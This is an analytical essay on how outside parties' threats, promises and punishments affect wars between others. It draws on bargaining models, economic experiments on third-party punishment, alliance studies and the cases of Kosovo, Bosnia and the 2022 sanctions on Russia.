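The effects on A's demand cancel in every row, so neither ally gets better terms. The effects on the risk of war cancel only when both outsiders send troops, which is Cetinyan's result again. The effects of opposed penalties add up and make war less likely, so two governments that hate each other can keep the peace between their allies, even if neither is trying to. The effects of opposed rescues also add up, but they make war more likely.

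When two outsiders promise troops to opposite sides, their promises are safe only if everyone expects both to keep them. Suppose A and B each hold half the valley, each would win half the time in a war without outsiders, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. A's patron is certain to help in a war, which raises A's chance of winning to 0.7. If B's patron also joins, A's chance returns to 0.5.

If A thinks B's patron will join with probability r, it expects 0.6 − 0.2r from a war. It attacks if r is below one-half. When A is sure that B's patron will join, it expects only 0.4 and does not attack. If A puts the probability at 40%, it expects 0.52 and attacks. If that estimate is accurate, four in ten of these wars spread to both patrons. B can make the same mistake about A's patron, and then each side wants to strike first. Germany misjudged Russia in this way in July 1914.

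A wider war may also do more damage to A and B. If both foresee the added damage, it deters them as a penalty would, but it does not deter a government that expects its enemy's patron to stay out. Opposed patrons are therefore most dangerous when each has convinced its own ally, but not its ally's enemy, that it will intervene. This can easily happen when patrons give assurances in private, or when a patron sends weapons while publicly denying any involvement.

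Third parties that back opposite sides can be useful once a war has started. Menninga (2023), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, argues that mediation works better when it includes third parties biased towards each side, because this makes it easier for each side to trust the other to keep a deal. For example, each patron might restrain its own ally. In the earlier surprise-attack example, two patrons could replace the sheriff if each was prepared to cut its ally's support by 0.1 for striking first.

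*Leanings and Dealings* offers similar evidence. It covers all mediation of civil wars by international organisations between 1975 and 2004, and finds that organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out of the conflict. Members with a stake may simply have tried harder, or chosen to mediate wars already close to a settlement. Their support for both sides may also have kept those wars going until the mediators arrived.

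## What experiments and the record of wars show

Experimenters can test the effect of a third party on a small scale by randomly assigning people to play a game with or without one. The record of wars covers threats that mattered far more, but their effects are much harder to measure, because governments chose when to make them and nobody can rerun the crisis of July 1914 without Russia's warning.

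### Whether bystanders will pay to punish

Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) tested whether a third party will punish at a loss, which is the assumption about deterrence that is hardest to defend in theory. In their game, A has 100 points and can give up to half of them to B, who has none. A third party with 50 points states how it will respond to each possible gift. Each point it spends on punishment takes three from A. It gains nothing by punishing and won't play again, so a selfish third party would never punish. Sixty-six students in Zurich played for real money, in groups of three.

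About 60% of the third parties punished any gift below half. When A gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, which took 42 from A. This is good evidence that some people will carry out a threat with no reputation or material gain at stake.

But their punishment was too mild to deter an A who cared only about money. On average, A lost 8.4 points for every 10 it kept back, so it still earned 8 points more by giving nothing than by giving half. The average gift was 24.5 points, not much more than the typical gift of about 20 when nobody can punish. The figure of 20 comes from other experiments, though, because everyone in this one faced a third party.

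A second game, with 72 students, is closer to a fight. A and B each have 10 points, which they can keep or give to each other, and the experimenter triples any points given. Each player ends up with 30 points if both give and 10 if both keep. If only one keeps, that player ends up with 40 and the other with nothing.

When one side had betrayed a cooperative partner, 46% of the third parties punished it. They took 10 points from it on average, almost exactly what it had gained by the betrayal. When both sides had kept their points, only 21% of the third parties punished, and each side lost less than 2 points on average. By the time an outsider has to act on its threat, both sides in a war often seem to be at fault, as in the second case. The experiment therefore supports a threat against a clear aggressor much better than a threat to punish both sides for fighting.

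Victims punished more than bystanders did. In a third game, with 92 students, player A lost about 14 points for every 10 kept back if player B could punish, but only 6 if the punisher came from another group. Carpenter and Matthews point out in *Norm Enforcement* that punishment by bystanders may have been too weak to make selfishness unprofitable only because there was a single bystander. Several bystanders might add their penalties together, or each might wait for another to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

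Later work confirms that many people punish on behalf of others, though not always a majority. In *Association Between Polymorphism (5-HTTLPR) of the Serotonin Transporter Gene and Behavioral Response*, 188 of 421 players, or 45%, paid to punish at least once.

### Whether the prospect of punishment deters

A third party's willingness to punish prevents harm only if it changes what the person who moves first does. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested this with 950 people. Player A had $20 and could keep it all or split it evenly with player B. Some people played with no third party, and others knew that a third party could take $5 or $10 from them.

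People who faced an ordinary third party shared no more often than people who faced none. This counts against the idea that the presence of a punisher is enough to deter, but the threat was weak in two ways. The most A could lose was $10, the same amount it gained by keeping everything, so even certain punishment would only have cancelled the gain. And the third party could take the money whatever A did, so sharing didn't protect A.

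The second weakness seems to have mattered. In another of the experiments, with 1,011 people, some faced a third party that could punish only those who kept everything. They shared more than people whose third party could punish anyone. This supports the deterrence view for cases where A can be sure of avoiding the penalty by behaving well. It also fits the earlier point that false alarms weaken a coalition's threat.

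Alam and Rai also told some players that the third party would get a bonus for punishing. These players shared less than people did with no third party, even though one might expect the bonus to strengthen the threat by making punishment more likely.

In a 12-round game with 668 people, paid third parties punished 72% of the players who kept everything, while unpaid ones punished 51%. Paid third parties also punished 23% of the players who had shared, compared with 8% for unpaid ones. But sharing fell in the first round with paid punishers, before anyone had seen how they punished. Alam and Rai think payment makes the meaning of a punishment unclear, because players can't tell whether the punisher disapproves of selfishness or just wants the money.

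In another experiment, with 994 people, a program punished every selfish choice and never punished sharing. Experiencing this punishment made sharing more common over eight rounds, but people who thought the punisher was paid still shared less, and the gap didn't shrink.

A third party that seizes a warring state's assets, or wants to weaken a rival, also gains from punishing. Its interest makes its threat more credible, but these experiments suggest that it may deter less than a disinterested third party would, because the target expects to suffer even if it keeps the peace. Victims may not realize this. When Alam and Rai let 399 people in B's position choose, 42.5% picked a paid punisher, 33% chose to have none and 24.5% picked an unpaid one. Those who picked a paid punisher able to impose severe penalties could expect about 20% less money than with no punisher.

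Punishment can also deter because people overestimate it. In *Third-party punishment increases cooperation in children through (misaligned) expectations and conditional cooperation* (2014), Lergetporer, Angerer and colleagues found that children cooperated more when a third party could punish them. This was partly because the children overestimated the punishment, and partly because they were more willing to cooperate if they expected others to.

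### What an explicit threat adds

None of these third parties could announce its threat. In *Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019) studied a game in which the punisher can do so, but there the punisher is the victim rather than a third party. The first player can share or grab, and grabbing raises the first player's pay by $10 if the second player accepts. The second player can instead punish a grab, but this leaves both with nothing, so a selfish second player would always accept a grab.

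The experiment, at Virginia Tech, had 294 participants who each played 20 rounds with changing partners. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first a written message. First players shared 58% of the time in those sessions and 41% in the others.

The table shows the simpler of two versions of the game, in which the message came before the first player acted. The last column gives the rate of punishment at which a first player who cared only about money would expect to earn the same from sharing as from grabbing.

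| First and second player's pay after sharing | After an accepted grab | Sharing without messages | Sharing with messages | Grabs punished, with messages | Rate at which grabbing stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9, $11 | $19, $1 | 68% | 85% | 50% | 53% |
| $8, $12 | $18, $2 | 65% | 75% | 50% | 56% |
| $7, $13 | $17, $3 | 35% | 63% | 31% | 59% |
| $6, $14 | $16, $4 | 14% | 35% | 24% | 63% |
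| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 8% | 25% | 20% | 67% |

Messages increased sharing in every row, even where punishing was expensive and second players rarely did it. About 54% of the messages contained a threat. When a threat failed, the second player carried it out 43% of the time, while second players who had sent some other message punished only about 20% of the time. Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute the difference to anger, since a player who makes a threat expects it to work and is more frustrated when it doesn't. But players chose whether to threaten, so those who did may have been more willing to punish from the start.

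Like the children, first players may have feared more punishment than they would have received. In the simpler version, after reading the messages, they put the chance of punishment at 60% on average. Second players put it at 45%, and punished 28% of the grabs that happened. The 28% figure is probably too low a measure of how dangerous the threats were, because the most convincing threats had presumably prevented a grab. The record of wars has the same problem on a larger scale.

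This is fairly strong evidence that people respond to threats they could dismiss as bluffs. Earlier experiments give reasons to doubt that the response lasts. Dufwenberg and colleagues cite one by Masclet and others, in which threats made people contribute more to a common fund but became less effective with repetition. In another, by Ellingsen and Johannesson, players carried out only one of the five threats they had a chance to carry out.

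Second players also earned more when they could send messages, and first players earned less, though the two players' combined earnings rose by about a dollar. A victim's threat in this game is therefore closer to a demand for better terms than to a neutral third party's penalty for fighting.

### Third parties with something to gain

Outsiders harmed by the spillover from a conflict have a selfish reason to step in. Fehr and Fischbacher deliberately excluded this motive, but Halevy and Halali (2015) centred their experiments on it. *What Makes Third Parties Intervene in a Conflict?* (Lee, 2015) describes their game, in which two disputants choose whether to cooperate or compete. A third party can introduce payments that reward cooperation and penalize competition, but its own earnings may then depend on what the disputants do.

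One experiment divided 506 people into disputants and third parties, and varied what the third parties stood to gain. More than 80% of those who could only gain from promoting cooperation intervened, compared with fewer than 8% of those who could only lose from it.

The second number seems to conflict with the 60% who paid to punish a selfish A. The difference may be that Fehr and Fischbacher's third parties were responding to a wrong, while Halevy and Halali's had to take a risk to keep two other people from competing. Anger might support a threat to punish an aggressor, but it gives an outsider little reason to invest in preventing a war that hasn't started.

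The mere possibility of intervention made the disputants cooperate more, and a higher chance of it increased cooperation further. This is the best experimental support for the claim that a self-interested third party can reduce conflict between others. But the intervention also included rewards, and in the formulas used earlier, paying B to keep the peace reduced the risk of war just as a penalty did. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of threats.

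In a later version of the game, groups played 60 rounds. When third parties could intervene from the beginning, cooperation continued after they lost that power. When they gained it only halfway through, they used it less, but cooperation still increased. Third parties were more likely to intervene after a round in which at least one side cooperated than after one in which both competed. If governments behave the same way, outsiders will be least willing to help when neither side is cooperating, which is when help is most needed.

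An outsider may also side with a party it profits from. In *Self-serving reward and punishment*, nearly half of the third parties who earned more when a selfish player earned more declined to punish that player. Only 11 decisions fell into this category, so the proportion is very uncertain, but the direction is unsurprising.

An experiment in Mali, summarised in Pollack Peacebuilding's *Recent Study Shows Why Unbiased Third-Party Intervention Is Effective*, used real peacekeepers as the third party. Participants sent money to partners who included Tuaregs, a minority with a history of conflict with the state, and some participants expected peacekeepers to fine uncooperative players. Fines by the United Nations had the largest effect, which the summary attributes to the UN appearing unbiased while French troops did not. That would support the view that a threat works better when it comes from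 a neutral party, and it agrees with the trouble that paid punishers had. But the summary is weak evidence by itself because it comes from a firm that sells mediation.

Mediators have been less effective in the laboratory than in theory. In one test, players with private information told the truth more often to a mediator than to each other, as theory predicts, but mediation didn't produce more peaceful settlements, even when the mediator was a computer following the best possible program. That program works only if nearly everyone is honest, and a little lying noticeably increased conflict.

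### What small games leave out

The students in Zurich earned about $17 each, and punishing someone who gave nothing cost them about four Swiss francs on average. Their choices show that people will pay something to enforce a rule, but not that a government would accept a recession or a war to do so. Governments might be more or less willing to punish than the students were. They have more to lose by punishing, but they also face voters, allies and future disputes, which students in a single anonymous game do not.

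In most of these experiments, punishers also lose much less than their targets do. *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment* argues that the usual ratio, in which one unit spent takes three from the target, makes punishment stronger than what is available in real life. An embargo can hurt the country that imposes it nearly as much as its target. The example embargo earlier in this account was even more favourable to the punisher than the usual ratio, since T lost 0.05 to take 0.2 from A.

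Fehr and Fischbacher's games also differ from war in two ways that make real threats harder to carry out or less painful for the person deciding. Nobody in the games could retaliate against the punisher, whereas a state that faces sanctions can cut off gas or fire missiles. A player who chose to be selfish also bore the whole penalty, while a ruler may pass most of it on to the population.

Most of the games also leave little or no room for bargaining. In some, B has to take whatever A gives, and in others B can only accept a fixed grab or punish it. These games can't test Cetinyan's view that the parties adjust their terms in a way that leaves the risk of war unchanged. Testing it would take a game in which A can make a range of demands, B can refuse them, and the experimenter varies whether the third party penalizes fighting or helps one side to win.

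### Why counting wars can mislead

Outside the laboratory, third parties usually make threats because war already looks likely. Consider a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, of which 100 are dangerous. Without a threat, 40% of the dangerous disputes and 2% of the others would end in war. A third party threatens both sides in every dangerous dispute and in no others, and this halves the risk of war in the disputes where it makes threats.

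War then follows 20 of the 100 disputes in which T made a threat, and 18 of the 900 in which it didn't. The threats prevented 20 wars, yet war is ten times as common in the disputes where T made a threat.

Many successful threats also go unrecorded. Suppose that in 60 of the 100 dangerous disputes A drops its plans before anyone notices a crisis. Historians will find the other 40, of which 20 ended in war, and the threat will seem to fail half the time, although A went to war in only a fifth of the disputes in which T threatened it.

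The record can also make threats look more effective than they are. A cautious T may threaten A only when it expects A to back down anyway, or may promise to defend only countries that nobody wants to attack. Its threats will then almost always appear to succeed, even if they have no effect.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing disputes that were equally dangerous apart from the threat. They can adjust for the distance between two countries, the size of their armies and their history of fighting, but they can't observe how badly a ruler wanted the territory, and that may have led T to make the threat.

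### Whether defence pacts deter

A defence pact is a third party's public threat to join a war against an attacker. Johnson and Leeds, in *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?* (2011), found that states with such pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to start a dispute. This supports the view that these threats deter attackers and counts against the idea that protection makes states reckless.

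Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers, however, found in *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015) that before the nuclear age, new defence pacts tended to be followed by more conflict. If the pacts caused this, they may have done so by frightening rivals or emboldening the allies.

Leeds and Johnson replied in 2017 that deterrence theory is about whether a pact makes states safer than they would be without one, and that comparing the years before and after signing doesn't test this. Kenwick and Vasquez answered that the evidence for a general deterrent effect was still fragile and depended on the period.

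The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a state usually faces a 4% chance of attack each year. A hostile government comes to power next door, raising the risk to 20%, and the state signs a pact that reduces it to 12%. The risk after signing is three times what it was in the years before, but two-fifths lower than the risk to an equally threatened state with no ally.

The second comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two states are otherwise similar. If the unprotected state has no ally because everyone expects it to lose, it was in more danger to begin with, and the comparison exaggerates the pact's effect. Neither approach fully solves the selection problem. On balance, the evidence suggests that pacts deterred war in the postwar period, but nuclear weapons and superpower rivalry also changed the risk of war in those years.

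Allies may also restrain the states they protect. Fang, Johnson and Leeds argue in *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014) that when an ally would prefer compromise, a challenged state is more likely to give way if it values the alliance and would struggle to replace it. They report statistical evidence for this from international crises. Crawford's condition for pivotal deterrence is similar, since a pivot can hold back only rivals that have no other state to turn to for support.

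This is moderate evidence that a third party's support needn't encourage fighting, because the third party can make its help depend on the good behaviour of the state it supports. The evidence covers only how that state behaves after someone has challenged it. A state that was cooperative during a crisis may still have helped cause it by refusing concessions for years when it felt safe.

### Expected intervention and civil war

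Kuperman's argument concerns rebels who hope that outsiders will save them. In many countries, though, the outsider most likely to intervene would help the government. Cunningham argues in *Preventing Civil War* (2016) that this prospect deters rebellion. Cunningham measured it by how subordinate a country was to the United States, reasoning that the United States would be readier to protect a government closely tied to it. Civil wars were less likely to begin in countries that were more subordinate.

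This needn't contradict Kuperman or Cetinyan. Kuperman expects help for rebels to encourage rebellion, so help for their opponents could well discourage it. Cetinyan's result covers only help that changes who would win, but foreign help for a government can also make a war much bloodier for the rebels.

Countries with close ties to the United States may have had fewer civil wars for other reasons. They may have been richer or had stronger police, or the United States may have avoided commitments to governments that were about to collapse. The finding is therefore moderate evidence that an outsider can deter rebellion by backing the existing government. It does not show whether the peace was fair, since a group that has given up on rebellion may still have good reason to rebel.

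Cunningham's result and the earlier finding about medium-sized kin groups across a border together suggest that expected help is least dangerous when both sides can be confident about who will get it.

### Punishment for killing civilians

A threat may fail to prevent a war and still affect how the two sides fight it. *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War* (Appel and Prorok 2018) examined every war between states from 1900 to 2003. Appel and Prorok reasoned that a government will expect punishment for killing civilians if its allies and trading partners have ratified treaties that forbid it. They found that governments killed fewer civilians when the ratifiers among their allies and trading partners were stronger.

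This is some of the most direct evidence that expected third-party punishment restrains governments, and it supports Kydd's proposal to penalize atrocities instead of strengthening the weaker side. It has no bearing on whether such punishment prevents wars from starting.

States also choose their partners, so a government that trades mostly with countries that have signed humanitarian treaties may share their objection to killing civilians. It would then have held back even if nobody had been watching. A better test would be whether a government became more restrained after an existing ally ratified a treaty, since the government's own values wouldn't have changed at the same time.

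### Bosnia and Kosovo

Kuperman's own evidence comes mainly from two wars in the former Yugoslavia, where he tried to establish what the rebels expected. Bosnia's Muslim leaders sought independence in 1992 even though Serb forces held most of the heavy weapons. In Kuperman's reading, they knew they couldn't win alone but thought foreign governments would have to protect the new state once they had recognised it. Recognition came in April 1992, but effective military intervention came only in 1995, after most of the war's roughly 100,000 victims had died.

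In Kosovo, the Albanian majority, led by Ibrahim Rugova, spent most of the 1990s resisting Serbian rule without violence. The settlement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 did nothing for them, which strengthened those who thought only violence would attract foreign help. The Kosovo Liberation Army then began attacking Serbian police and officials. One of its leaders, Hashim Thaçi, later acknowledged that it had known these attacks would bring reprisals against civilians. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999, and Serbia lost control of Kosovo. During the bombing, Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of the province.

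Kosovo is the stronger case for Kuperman, because the Albanians' grievance existed for years before the war and so can't easily explain when the fighting began. But the Albanian state collapsed in 1997, and looted army weapons became cheap just across the border. Even a group with no hope of intervention might have fought harder once it could buy rifles. Thaçi's admission is better evidence than the timing, since it concerns what the KLA expected from its own attacks.

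In *Third-Party Intervention and Escalation in Kosovo* (2005), Grigorian disputes that the rebels' hopes of NATO intervention explain the war. He argues that if Serbia had expected NATO to intervene, it should have refused to be provoked. The rebels' hopes can explain why they attacked, but an explanation of the war must also account for Serbia's response.

Serbia may have doubted that NATO would act, or may have thought that it would lose Kosovo even if it showed restraint. NATO's threat also failed to hold back the KLA after the cease-fire of October 1998, so Serbian restraint might have invited more attacks. Each of these explanations is consistent with some role for moral hazard, but in each the war also depended on another factor.

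The two cases are good evidence that expecting rescue can encourage rebellion, but very weak evidence of how often it does, because Kuperman chose places where a rebellion had happened. To estimate that frequency, one would also have to count groups that hoped for foreign help and stayed peaceful, or that were kept safe because their government feared intervention.

### The sanctions threatened over Ukraine

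In December 2021, as Russia massed troops near Ukraine, President Biden warned President Putin that an invasion would bring severe economic penalties. The G7 governments repeated the warning within days. Biden also said he did not intend to send American troops to fight in Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. The G7 governments then carried out their threat. Among other measures, they froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

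This was plainly a failure of deterrence, but it has several possible explanations. Putin may have valued control of Ukraine so highly that no economic penalty would have stopped him. He may have expected a quick victory that would leave Europe little reason to keep up the sanctions. Or he may have expected much milder sanctions, like those that followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Russia had left a large part of its reserves where Western governments could freeze them, which suggests that he didn't foresee at least this penalty and so couldn't have been deterred by it.

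How much one failed threat should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Suppose the chance of an invasion without a threat was 60%, and someone thinks it equally likely that threats of sanctions do nothing and that they halve the risk. A useless threat would fail 60% of the time and a useful one 30%. After one failure, this person should think it 67% likely that such threats are useless, up from 50%. If they had instead thought it equally likely that threats do nothing and that they cut the risk to 5%, one failure should raise that figure from 50% to 92%.

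Russia's invasion is strong evidence against the belief that threatening sanctions makes war nearly impossible, but only weak evidence against the belief that it makes war less likely. It also can't be used to judge every kind of threat, because the governments that threatened sanctions had ruled out fighting Russia, the penalty that might have mattered most to it.
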